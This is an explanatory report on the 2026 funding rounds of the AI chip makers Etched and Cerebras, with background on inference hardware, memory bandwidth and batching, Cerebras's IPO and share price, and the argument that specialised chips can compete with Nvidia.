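# The 2026 funding of Etched and Cerebras and their challenge to Nvidia

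## How AI chips run a model and what limits their speed

Etched and Cerebras are American companies that design chips for running AI models, a market in which Nvidia is by far the largest supplier. On 13 January 2026, Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Etched Raises $500 Million to Take on Nvidia* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Etched had raised about $500 million at a valuation of $5 billion. A few hours later, Bloomberg's *Cerebras in Discussions to Raise Funds at $22 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Cerebras was in talks to raise roughly $1 billion. Both companies design their chips around the fact that a language model does little arithmetic when writing an answer but reads a great deal from memory.

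### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with text. Training sets those numbers by running the model over large amounts of data for weeks. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. Raghuram and Wang (2026), in *How to Win the Largest Market in AI*, compare training to making a film because the developer pays for it once per model, while the cost of inference grows with every question anyone asks. They write for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Etched, so they have a stake in the idea that inference deserves its own hardware. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, similarly hold that the cost of inference decides whether AI is economically viable. Both work at Google, which designs its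 own AI chips.

Most training and inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable processors that carry out many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built them for graphics, and the design turned out to suit neural networks. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one kind of work, which gives up flexibility to do that work faster or more cheaply. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) classifies both Cerebras's and Etched's chips as ASICs.

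### One request, from prompt to answer

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Suppose a user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer, the mix that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses to represent general use. The model has 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and runs on a single B200, a recent Nvidia GPU. According to Patel and Singh, the B200 can perform 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has 192 gigabytes of memory, which the processor can read at 8 terabytes per second.

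The first stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. The chip reads each weight from memory and applies it to all 8,000 tokens. Each weight requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the prompt needs about 1.1 quadrillion operations, which take the B200 half a second. (This leaves out the attention calculation, which relates tokens to one another and grows with the length of the text.) Reading the 70 gigabytes of weights takes less than a hundredth of a second. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed of prefill, which engineers call compute-bound.

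Prefill also produces the KV cache. For every token, each layer of the model stores intermediate results called "keys" and "values", which the model uses to process later tokens. Without them, it would have to recompute the whole text at every step. Wafer's *breaking down Etched's Sohu* calculates the size of the cache for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each of the model's 80 layers stores 8 pairs of keys and values per token, and each key and each value contains 128 numbers. At one byte per number, that is about 160 kilobytes per token, so our 8,000-token prompt produces a cache of roughly 1.3 gigabytes.

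In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip must read all the weights again, along with the KV cache. It uses each weight once per read, whereas prefill used it 8,000 times. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.06 milliseconds and the reading takes almost 9 milliseconds, so decode is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. The 1,000-token answer takes about nine seconds, compared with half a second to process the 8,000-token prompt.

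These tendencies can shift. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found in simulations that prefill becomes more sensitive to memory bandwidth when prompts are very short, and that decode becomes more sensitive to arithmetic speed when a chip serves many requests together.

Because prefill and decode need such different things from a chip, an operator can run them on separate machines, which is called disaggregated inference. One set of chips runs prefill and sends the KV cache over a fast network to another set, which runs decode. According to *HyPAIC* (2026), the practice is now common in data centres with many accelerators. The two sets may be the same model of GPU or different kinds of chip. Using different kinds lets a company sell a decode-only machine to a customer who keeps GPUs for prefill.

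### The ceiling on speed for one user

If reading from memory sets the pace of decode, the fastest possible speed for one user follows from a single division:

**maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

In the example, dividing 8 terabytes per second by 70 gigabytes gives a limit of about 114 tokens per second. More arithmetic units would not raise it. Storing each weight in two bytes would halve the limit to 57, and using half a byte would double it, which is one reason developers put so much effort into low-precision formats. Long texts lower the limit because the chip must also read the KV cache. At 128,000 tokens, the cache adds about 20 gigabytes to every read, and the limit drops to 88. Newer memory raises it. Based on Ma and Patterson's figures, a GPU of Nvidia's Rubin generation has eight memory stacks at about 2 terabytes per second each, which would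 put the limit for the same model at around 230.

The obvious remedy is to spread the model over several chips so that each reads only its share, but this works only up to a point. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) adds communication time to the reading time, because the chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as more chips take part. Adding chips therefore shortens the reading but lengthens the communication, and beyond a certain number of chips the model runs more slowly. For the 70-billion-parameter model and the B200's bandwidth, with Erdil's assumption of about a microsecond for each hop between chips, the simplest version of the formula puts that number at about nine. The speed is then roughly 440 tokens per second, less than half of what nine times the bandwidth would suggest. The formula is crude, and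 a better network would change the figure, but it shows why designers of inference chips care so much about the links between chips.

In practice, GPUs run well below the speed their memory bandwidth would allow. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, examines GLM-5, a large model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on a server with eight B200s. The server has a total bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second and each token requires about 21 gigabytes of weights, so one user could in theory receive about 3,000 tokens per second. In the article's benchmark, with short prompts, conventional software reached at most 256. The article attributes the gap to delays rather than bandwidth. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, launched one after another, and does little useful work while each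 one starts up and finishes. Software that compiles the whole decode stage into one continuous program nearly doubled the speed, to 494 tokens per second. Epoch AI fitted its own performance model to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia hardware and estimated an effective bandwidth of 30 percent of the nominal figure, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step.

Speculative decoding can produce more than one token from each read of the model's weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. The ceiling therefore applies to passes through the large model rather than to tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the best current methods triple decode speed at a given number of users, so quoted speeds are hard to compare unless they state whether speculative decoding was used.

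### Serving many users at once

A chip that gives one user 114 tokens per second uses almost none of its arithmetic capacity, but its owner is paying for all of it. Batching uses the idle capacity by serving many requests together. At each step, the chip reads the weights once and produces a token for every request. This steeply increases throughput, the total number of tokens per second across all users.

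All requests share one read of the weights at each step, but each request has its own KV cache, which the chip must also read. The table divides memory bandwidth by the bytes read per step for the same 70-billion-parameter model on one B200, with weights and cache both stored at one byte per number. The results are upper limits because they leave out the losses just described.

| Requests served together | Tokens of text per request | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
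|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 71 GB | 113 | 113 |
| 64 | 4,000 | 111 GB | 72 | 4,600 |
| 190 | 4,000 | 192 GB | 42 | 7,900 |
| 5 | 128,000 | 172 GB | 46 | 230 |

Going from one request to 64 multiplies the total output by about 40 and slows each user by a little over a third, a trade almost any operator would accept. Tripling the batch from there adds only about 70 percent to the output, because by then most of what the chip reads is cache. The batch can't grow further, since 190 caches and the weights fill the B200's 192 gigabytes. Even then, the arithmetic takes only half as long as the reading. With long texts, the memory fills after five requests, and the total output is barely twice that of the single short request in the first row.

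Model designers have therefore worked hard to shrink the cache. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, stored separate keys and values for each of its attention heads, the parallel units that relate tokens to one another. Patel and Singh calculate that a text of 128,000 tokens, far longer than GPT-3 could take, would have needed a cache of 618 gigabytes, more than the model's own weights. Later models share keys and values among heads or compress them.

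When memory is plentiful, arithmetic becomes the limit as the batch grows. In Erdil's simplest case, which ignores the cache, the best batch size is the one at which reading from memory and arithmetic take equally long. A smaller batch wastes arithmetic capacity, while a larger one makes every user wait longer without raising throughput. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, reaches this point on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000-token prompts, but at only 130 with 25,000-token prompts. The estimate counts prefill and decode together. Coding agents work with very long texts, so they are expensive to serve whether memory or arithmetic is the limit.

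Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 are both mixture-of-experts models, as are many of the largest models now in use. Such a model divides much of its network into "experts" (DeepSeek-V3 has 256) and uses only a few for each token. With a single user, the chips therefore read far less from memory. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, but the chips read only 21 gigabytes per token. All the experts still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need any of them. In a large batch, different requests use different experts, so the saving in reading largely disappears. In Epoch AI's model of a busy rack, the chips read all 500 gigabytes of Kimi's weights at every step.

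### The throughput-interactivity curve

An operator can run the same machine with small batches or large ones, so no single number describes how fast it is. Interactivity usually means the tokens per second that one user receives. At an interactivity of 50, a new token appears every 20 milliseconds, as SemiAnalysis explains in its guide to the InferenceX benchmark. Voice assistants and interactive coding need high interactivity, while a job that summarises documents overnight does not. The industry compares inference hardware by plotting throughput against interactivity for every batch size and setting, then comparing the curves formed by the outermost points. SemiAnalysis defines this curve, the *Pareto frontier*, as the set of points that no other measured point beats on both measures.

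Throughput falls steeply as interactivity rises. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues show, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second for each user cuts throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second per GPU to 200. Since the GPU costs the same per hour either way, serving each user ten times as fast makes each token about thirty times as expensive to produce. Prices already reflect this. Early in 2026 Anthropic charged roughly 6 to 12 times its normal price for a "Fast Mode" of its Claude model that ran 2.5 times as fast. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) attributes the premium to smaller batches on ordinary hardware.

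A fair comparison of two machines measures how much each produces at the same interactivity. A machine is better along the whole curve if it produces more at every speed a customer might want. Having the highest throughput or the fastest single stream doesn't establish this, because two curves can cross. One machine may be far ahead at 500 tokens per second per user and far too expensive at 50, so buyers can learn little about the rest of the curve from a single published point. SemiAnalysis often counts throughput per GPU, but a "chip" can be anything from a thumbnail-sized piece of silicon to an entire wafer, so the useful measures across different designs are tokens per dollar and tokens per unit of electric power.

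### HBM and SRAM

The curve's height at its fast end depends largely on the kind of memory. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Current accelerators have 80 to 192 gigabytes of HBM and read it at 2 to 8 terabytes per second, according to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026). HBM is expensive, at about $15 per gigabyte for the HBM3E generation, and the same paper puts it at 35 to 45 percent of the cost of making an accelerator.

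SRAM sits inside the processor, so data travels a very short distance. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, describes DRAM (the type of memory in HBM stacks) as about ten times slower. SRAM's drawback is its size, because each cell takes six transistors. An industry manager quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* says SRAM cells have stopped shrinking, so newer manufacturing processes no longer help much.

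Cerebras's current chip, the WSE-3, is a wafer-scale chip, made from nearly a whole silicon wafer, whereas other companies cut many small chips from one. Patel and Singh list it at 44 gigabytes of SRAM, read at 21,000 terabytes per second, on 46,225 square millimetres of silicon. That is over 2,600 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 but less than a quarter of the capacity. The WSE-3 also stores far less data per square millimetre than HBM, the memory used in the B200. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* puts one layer of HBM3 at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, about 20 times the wafer's density, and a stack has up to a dozen such layers. Some of the wafer's area, however, is taken up by processor cores.

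Dividing bandwidth by capacity gives the number of times per second that a chip can read its entire memory. For a B200, this is about 42. In the third row of the table, the memory is full and the chip reads all of it for every token, so each user gets 42 tokens per second. For the WSE-3, the figure is over 470,000, far more than any user needs. According to *RPU* (2026), a proposal for another kind of inference chip, designers who use HBM "buy bandwidth via capacity", adding stacks for speed and ending up with memory they do not fill, while those who use SRAM add chips for capacity and end up with bandwidth they cannot use.

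Getting memory capacity from SRAM takes a lot of silicon. The chip company Groq put about 230 megabytes of SRAM on each of its first processors, and Patel and Singh report that serving a 70-billion-parameter model took around 576 of them in nine racks. They delivered about 300 tokens per second to each user, roughly ten times as many as Nvidia's older H100. Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM alone is not enough, because language models soon outgrew it and both Groq and Cerebras later had to add external memory. The growth of mixture-of-experts models also makes it harder to rely on SRAM. GLM-5's weights, even at half a byte each, take up about 370 gigabytes, more than eight times what a WSE-3 holds.

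### Pre-money and post-money valuation

When a company sells new shares to investors, the pre-money valuation is the value the parties put on it before the investment, and the post-money valuation is that value plus the new money. The new investors' share of the company is the amount they invest divided by the post-money valuation.

Bloomberg's $22 billion valuation of Cerebras was pre-money. *Cerebras* (Chowdhry, 2026) reported that the company raised $1 billion at a post-money valuation of about $23 billion when it closed the round in February, so the two reports agree, and the new investors bought about 4.3 percent of the company. Bloomberg's January story gave Etched's valuation as $5 billion without specifying whether it was pre-money or post-money. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nvidia Rival Etched Steps Out of Stealth With $5B Valuation* later identified it as post-money,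 so the $500 million investment bought 10 percent of the company. If the valuation had been pre-money, the investment would have bought 9.1 percent.

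## The funding rounds of 2026

Etched sold new shares three times between December 2025 and August 2026 and raised $1.5 billion. Cerebras sold shares twice, to private investors in February and to the public in May, and raised about $7.4 billion. Both of Bloomberg's January reports correctly gave the amount and the valuation, although Etched took more than five months to confirm its round.

| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Share of company sold |
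|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etched | December 2025 (announced 30 June 2026) | $500 million | $5 billion post-money | Stripes | 10% |
| Cerebras | 4 February 2026 | $1 billion | about $23 billion post-money | Tiger Global | 4.3% |
| Cerebras | 14 May 2026 | $6.38 billion | $56.4 billion at the offer price | none (public offering) | about 11% |
| Etched | 23 July 2026 | $300 million | $10.3 billion post-money | Sequoia Capital | 2.9% |
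| Etched | 18 August 2026 | $700 million | $21 billion (pre- or post-money not stated) | Jane Street | 3.2–3.3% |

The last column shows the amount raised divided by the post-money valuation. In a private round, the lead investor negotiates the price with the company and usually puts in the most money. The other investors join on much the same terms.

### The two companies before these rounds

Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, was founded in 2015, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). It has built its business on wafer-scale chips. Andrew Feldman is its chief executive, and co-founder Sean Lie is its chief technology officer. Startups usually letter their funding rounds in order, starting with Series A after a small "seed" round, so private investors had already financed Cerebras many times before its Series H in February. The company had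 also filed to go public in September 2024 and later withdrew the filing.

Etched is much younger. Mullick (2026), in *Etched draws funding offers at over $40 billion valuation*, reports that Gavin Uberti, Chris Zhu and Robert Wachen left Harvard to start it. Sequoia Capital, which led the July round, writes in *Partnering with Etched* that the three were in their dorm rooms in 2022, when few people thought inference needed its own hardware. The deal database StartupIntros (2024) lists a $120 million Series A in June 2024, led by the venture firms Positive Sum and Primary Venture Partners. The individual investors it lists include Peter Thiel, who also invested in later rounds.

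### The January reports

Bloomberg's sources said that the investment firm Stripes (not the payments firm Stripe) had led Etched's round, and that Thiel, Positive Sum and Ribbit Capital had also invested. The sources asked for anonymity because Etched had not announced the deal.

On the same day, SiliconANGLE's *AI chip unicorns Etched.ai and Cerebras Systems get big funding boost* (2026) reported that Etched itself said it had closed the round at a valuation of more than $5 billion. This conflicts with Bloomberg's account. Etched's later statements favour Bloomberg's version, since in June the company still described its earlier rounds as unannounced.

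The Cerebras story had thinner sourcing. Bloomberg relied on one person, who said the deal was still under discussion and the company still intended to go public. SiliconANGLE credited the news site The Information with a similar report, and wrote that the investment would lift Cerebras's value to "more than $22 billion", which conflates the pre-money and post-money valuations.

### How the companies confirmed them

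In a press release dated 3 February, Cerebras (2026) announced that it had closed a $1 billion round led by Tiger Global, an investment firm. The other investors it named were Benchmark, Fidelity Management & Research, Atreides Management, Alpha Wave Global, Altimeter, Coatue, 1789 Capital and AMD. Most of these are funds, but AMD makes GPUs that compete with Nvidia's. Cerebras did not disclose how much each investor put in, but the whole round bought only 4.3 percent of the company, so AMD must have bought less than that.

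Etched did not announce its fundraising until 30 June, when it also announced its working chip and its first customer contracts (Etched, 2026). It confirmed the amount and the post-money valuation and dated the round to December, so the deal was already several weeks old when Bloomberg's sources described it. Etched did not name the lead investor, but Ken Fox, the founder of Stripes, said in the same release that his firm had led the Series B. This fits Bloomberg's account, since the July round was the Series C.

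Etched named many more investors than Bloomberg had:

- **Trading and quantitative investment firms:** Jane Street, Hudson River Trading, Jump Trading and Two Sigma.
- **Venture and investment firms:** Stripes, Ribbit Capital, Radical Ventures, Primary, Positive Sum and VentureTech Alliance.
- **Individuals:** Thiel, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy.

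The list does not separate the December investors from earlier ones, so it doesn't show who bought at the $5 billion price. Etched called VentureTech Alliance's investment "strategic" and presented the round as a sign of a close partnership with the world's leading chip manufacturer, which must be TSMC, the maker of Etched's chip.

In January, Bloomberg put Etched's total funding at almost $1 billion, but in June Etched put it at $800 million. This may be partly because Etched's figure excludes its $120 million Series A. Etched described the $800 million as money from "multiple unannounced financing rounds", and StartupIntros says the Series A was announced in 2024. Adding the Series A brings the total to $920 million, close to Bloomberg's figure.

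However, at the end of the same release Etched said only that it had raised $800 million. Sacra's *Etched*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, treats this as the total for all rounds up to that point. If Sacra is right, Bloomberg's figure was nearly $200 million too high. Either way, Etched has not explained some of its fundraising in detail. Subtracting the December round from $800 million leaves $300 million, and the Series A accounts for at most $120 million of that.

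### Cerebras's public offering

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. Before the sale, the banks that manage it, called underwriters, publish a price range and collect orders from large investors. The company and the banks then set one price for everyone who buys shares in the offering.

Cerebras priced its shares at $185 on 13 May. The expected range had been $150 to $160, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras prices its shares at $185 ahead of biggest tech IPO* (2026). The article described an exceptionally strong market, in which shares in Intel, AMD and the memory maker Micron had each risen by more than 80 percent in a month. Quartz (2026) reported orders for more than 20 times the available shares. With 30 million on sale, that is over 600 million shares, about twice as many as the whole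 company had. The figure probably overstates how much investors were prepared to buy, because those who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want.

Early reports put the proceeds of Cerebras's IPO at about $5.5 billion and later ones at $6.4 billion, and both are correct. The first figure covers 30 million shares at $185 each. The second includes another 4.5 million shares that the underwriters had an option to buy at the same price. They had used the whole option when Cerebras (2026) announced the closing of the offering on 15 May, which brought the total to 34.5 million shares and about $6.38 billion before the banks' fees and other expenses. Cerebras described the offering as the largest IPO by any semiconductor company, according to Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026).

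Cerebras began trading on the Nasdaq on 14 May under the symbol CBRS. Converge Digest reported that the shares rose 68 percent on the first day, which implies a price of about $311. Cerebras received none of that increase because it had already sold the 34.5 million shares in the offering at $185. Selling them at $311 would have raised roughly $4.3 billion more. That gain went to the investors who bought shares in the offering, at least to those who sold quickly.

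The Cryptonomist's *Cerebras IPO prices above range at $185, values company at $56.4B* (2026) gives the valuation at the offer price, nearly two and a half times the February figure. It includes the shares sold in the offering, so it is comparable to a post-money valuation. Dividing the valuation by the $185 offer price gives about 305 million shares, of which the public bought 11 percent.

Cerebras also borrowed money. Converge Digest lists a $1 billion working-capital loan from OpenAI, which is also a customer, and an $850 million revolving credit facility added in April. The revolving facility lets Cerebras borrow up to the limit, repay and borrow again. The table excludes loans because they do not give the lender a share of the company.

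Cerebras did not state a purpose for the money when it announced the February round or the closing of the share sale. The credit facility was meant to support the expansion of its data centres. On the first-quarter earnings call, management named data-centre capacity as the main limit on growth, ahead of demand or wafer supply. Cerebras increasingly runs its machines itself and sells access to them, so it has to pay for buildings and equipment before customers pay. At the end of March, before the public offering, it held $3.3 billion in cash and short-term investments.

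### Etched's two summer rounds

Etched raised money twice within a month. On 23 July, it announced in *Accelerating Inference* (2026) that it had raised $300 million at a $10.3 billion valuation in a round led by Sequoia Capital. Sequoia gave the valuation as $10 billion pre-money, so the $10.3 billion is post-money. Etched told Reuters (*AI chip startup Etched raises $300 million at $10.3 billion valuation*, 2026) that no Sequoia-led Series C had ever had a higher valuation.

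The other investors were Andreessen Horowitz, Jane Street, Diffusion, Argo and SK Hynix, a South Korean manufacturer of HBM. Nvidia was probably not an investor, although one trade report named it as a backer. Etched, Sequoia and Reuters all listed investors, and none of them included Nvidia. Etched's list is the fullest of the three (the other two omit Argo), and a startup would have little reason to leave out such a prominent investor.

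On 18 August, Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) announced another $700 million at a $21 billion valuation. Jane Street, the trading firm that had just received Etched's first rack of hardware, led the round. Stanciuc (2026), in *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*, counts 26 days between this announcement and the previous one. Earlier backers Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Thiel, Stripes, Primary, Positive Sum, Diffusion and Argo bought more shares. Kleiner Perkins, Bain Capital Ventures, Neo, Blackstone and Tiger Global joined them. Tiger Global had led Cerebras's February round, so it now owned shares in both companies.

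Etched was discussing the second valuation before the first round had closed, so events in those 26 days may not explain it, although Etched did say that Jane Street led the second round after testing its hardware. PYMNTS's *AI Chip Startup Etched Eyes $20 Billion Valuation* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 17 July, six days before the Sequoia announcement, that Etched was in talks at about $20 billion while still raising money at $10 billion. The Journal described such back-to-back rounds as increasingly common in Silicon Valley during the AI boom, and as a sign of the leading companies' bargaining power over investors.

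A valuation rises with the cash that a round brings in as well as with the price of a share. To find the change in the share price alone, one compares the post-money valuation of one round with the pre-money valuation of the next. Between December and July, Etched's went from $5 billion to $10 billion, so the price doubled. For August the answer depends on what the $21 billion includes:

- **If it is post-money**, the pre-money valuation was $20.3 billion, and the share price rose 97 percent from July.
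- **If it is pre-money**, the share price rose 104 percent.

In both cases, the shares that investors bought for $500 million in December were worth about $2 billion on paper eight months later. This assumes that Etched issued no other shares in the meantime, for example to employees. Any such shares would make the gain somewhat smaller. Investors in the three rounds together bought a little over 15 percent of the company.

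Etched was more explicit than Cerebras about how it would use the money. In June it said it was increasing production to meet demand. It told Reuters that the July money would go towards expanding production and installing machines for customers, and in August it said the new money was "to accelerate production". Hardware companies have to pay their manufacturers well before customers pay for the finished machines. In July Etched said it had started fabricating "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of inference clusters", an amount similar in scale to the round it was announcing. These upfront costs may help explain why it returned to investors so soon.

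On 5 October the news site TechCrunch, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Etched was considering offers for another funding round. According to Mullick's summary, well-known investment firms had offered to invest at a valuation of about $40 billion and less prominent ones at up to $50 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and Etched declined to comment. By early December no completed deal had become public, so $21 billion remained the highest valuation at which Etched was known to have sold shares.

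### Cerebras's market value since May

Etched's valuation changes only when it sells shares or someone reports an offer, while Cerebras's has changed every trading day since May. Reuters reported that Cerebras shares closed on 30 November about 46 percent below the offer price. That puts them at roughly $100, about two-thirds below the first-day price of $311.

Reuters gave the company's market value that day as $24.19 billion. Using the same share count for both dates, the value had fallen 46 percent from the offer price in May. The published figures show a larger fall of 57 percent, from $56.4 billion, because the May valuation implies about 305 million shares and Reuters' figure implies about 242 million. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and others have the right to acquire but do not yet own, which analysts often add when they value a newly listed company. The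 fall would be from about $45 billion to $24.19 billion using 242 million shares, or from $56.4 billion to about $30 billion in November using 305 million.

The next day, Cerebras and Nvidia announced that they would collaborate on disaggregated inference, with Nvidia's GPUs handling prefill and Cerebras's machines handling decode. Nvidia said the multiyear collaboration includes joint engineering of software and rack-scale systems. Cerebras's shares rose about 26 percent during the day and closed 17.29 percent higher, according to *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The closing price valued the company at about $28 billion, based on Reuters' share count, but was still about 37 percent below the price the first public investors had paid.

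## The case that specialised chips can take business from Nvidia

The investors in these rounds were betting that a machine designed for inference can do the work so much faster or more cheaply than a GPU that customers will switch. The founders and backers of both companies agree on most of this argument but disagree about what customers want most. Cerebras expects them to pay for speed, while Etched expects them to choose whatever produces the most tokens per dollar and per watt.

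### The growth of inference

Training is a one-off cost for each model, so inference should take up more of the spending as AI spreads. In its share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) splits growth in inference demand into three factors: the number of users, how often they use AI, and how much computing each use takes. The factors multiply, so if all three doubled, demand would rise eightfold. Reasoning models have increased the computing needed for each use because they plan and check their work before answering.

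Google's token counts are good evidence of this growth. Raghuram and Wang cite its announcement in May 2026 that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products (about 1.2 billion per second). That was roughly 300 times as many as two years earlier, which means the number doubled about every three months. But Google designs its own chips for this work, so the figure shows demand for inference rather than a market open to Etched or Cerebras.

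Cerebras quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that spending on training infrastructure and the part of inference Cerebras could serve will grow 28 percent a year, from $251 billion in 2025 to $672 billion in 2029. Spending on inference is expected to grow more than twice as fast as spending on training. Google's token count grew about seventeenfold a year. Even if Google is an extreme case, the gap between token growth and spending growth suggests that the price of a token will keep falling steeply. A chip company's income therefore won't simply follow the token count. The company has to keep making tokens cheaper, or sell a kind of token that holds its price.

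### Large and stable workloads

Raghuram and Wang base their main claim on history. People run a workload on general-purpose hardware while it is small or still changing, then move it to hardware designed for it once it is large and stable. Graphics moved from the CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, to the GPU, and internet traffic moved to dedicated switch chips from companies such as Broadcom.

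Size matters because the cost of designing a chip is fixed. If a design cost $500 million (a figure chosen for illustration), it would add $50,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000, but only $500 in a run of a million. Stability matters because chips take years to develop. Etched's founders started in 2022 and delivered their first rack in the summer of 2026, so they had to guess years ahead what models would need, and the customer will want to use the machine for several years after that.

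Cerebras's founders cite other precedents in their letter to investors. They say the personal computer made the x86 processor successful, as graphics did for the GPU and mobile phones did for the ARM processor. These examples fit less well because x86 and ARM processors run almost any program. Their success shows that a new workload can bring new suppliers to the top, not that a specialised chip can beat a general-purpose one. The GPU began as a specialised chip, but it became dominant in AI because it had become flexible enough to run whatever researchers thought of. A closer precedent is Google, which has designed its own AI chips since the early 2010s and has been followed by Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

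Etched's investors describe the stability of inference differently. Raghuram and Wang's argument depends on a stable workload. Sequoia Capital, which led the round that their firm joined, writes that models change every few weeks, context lengths grow and developers keep reinventing attention. Both can be right, because a chip designer can count on every current language model to read weights from memory and multiply matrices, even though the size of the cache and the arrangement of experts keep changing.

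Etched has already widened its focus. Mamoon Hamid of Kleiner Perkins, which joined the August round, recalls that the founders first bet on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and later on inference in general. Raghuram and Wang now stress that the machine can run other designs too. A broader chip is a safer bet, but it probably gives up some of the advantage that specialisation was meant to bring.

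Cerebras's managers described a related risk on their first earnings call, in June, which MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026) transcribes. A customer that buys one kind of chip for prefill and another for decode has to predict its mix of long prompts and long answers. If the actual mix is different, some of the hardware sits idle. They concluded that disaggregated inference is worth most to very large cloud companies, which can steer suitable traffic towards it.

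### Income from a limited supply of power

Raghuram and Wang write that data centres now run short of power before they run short of money, and they call tokens per watt "the real currency of inference". The reasoning comes down to a short formula:

**income per second = power × tokens per joule × price per token**

A watt is one joule per second, so "tokens per watt" (strictly, tokens per second per watt) is the same as tokens per joule.

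In July, Etched was setting up a 10-megawatt site. If the machines at a site that size produced one token per joule, they would produce 10 million tokens per second. At $1 per million tokens, the operator would earn about $315 million a year. Hardware that produced two tokens per joule would double that income on the same power. The electricity, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost only about $7 million a year. Efficiency is therefore valuable mainly because it lets an operator who can't get more power sell more tokens, and much less because it lowers the electricity bill. Where power is easy to get, the price of the machines matters more and tokens per dollar is the better measure.

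Power seems to be scarce. In June, Cerebras named data centres as the limit on its growth, and its largest contract, with OpenAI, is measured in power (750 megawatts of computing) instead of machines. Etched names power and memory as the two bottlenecks in a July release, carried in StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation* (2026). Other chip companies now advertise in terms of power too. Rojas (2026), in *A Seoul chip startup closed a $620 million round this fall*, reports the startup's claim that its chip serves twice as many users per kilowatt as a leading rival's card.

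The claim that specialised chips get more tokens from each joule is the weaker part of the argument, because the evidence so far comes mostly from the companies that make them. As with throughput, a figure for tokens per watt means little without the interactivity at which it was measured.

### Feldman's case for speed

Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, focuses on the price of each token. If customers pay more for tokens that arrive sooner, a machine can bring in more revenue per watt without producing more tokens. "How big is the market for slow search?" Feldman asked on the June call. He argues that people would demand payment to go back to dial-up internet, and that fast inference will likewise grow from a niche into nearly the whole market.

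An analyst on the call said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had put fast inference at 25 percent of the inference market. Feldman replied that Cerebras saw the whole market as open to fast inference, but conceded that his argument and the GPU makers' were both in some way self-interested.

The argument is stronger for agents, because an agent works through a task in many steps, each depending on the last. Suppose a coding agent writes 50,000 tokens during a task. At 50 tokens per second, the developer waits almost 17 minutes; at 500, the wait is less than two. The gain shrinks if the agent also does work that a faster AI chip can't speed up. If the agent also spends five minutes running tests, the total time drops from about 22 minutes to 7, so the task finishes only about three times as fast even though the agent writes tokens ten times as fast.

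Some customers pay for speed. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that SemiAnalysis, a firm of chip analysts, put 80 percent of its spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into a fast mode at six times the normal price. Its developers preferred that mode to a better model without it. If the other 20 percent went on tokens at the normal price, 60 percent of the firm's tokens still came at ordinary speed. SemiAnalysis is also only one customer, and Anthropic appears to get the extra speed by running smaller batches on ordinary hardware, so customers' willingness to pay for speed does not necessarily bring business to Cerebras.

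Cerebras's sales are broader evidence. Cerebras (2026) announced that its cloud business nearly quadrupled in the second quarter. It also signed new agreements to supply cloud capacity to the coding companies Cognition and Lovable, according to StorageNewsletter (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue from cloud and other services rose 265 percent from a year earlier to $141.9 million, while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Management had told analysts in June that it expected much of the second-half growth to come from OpenAI, so the increase doesn't show how many other customers want its cloud services.

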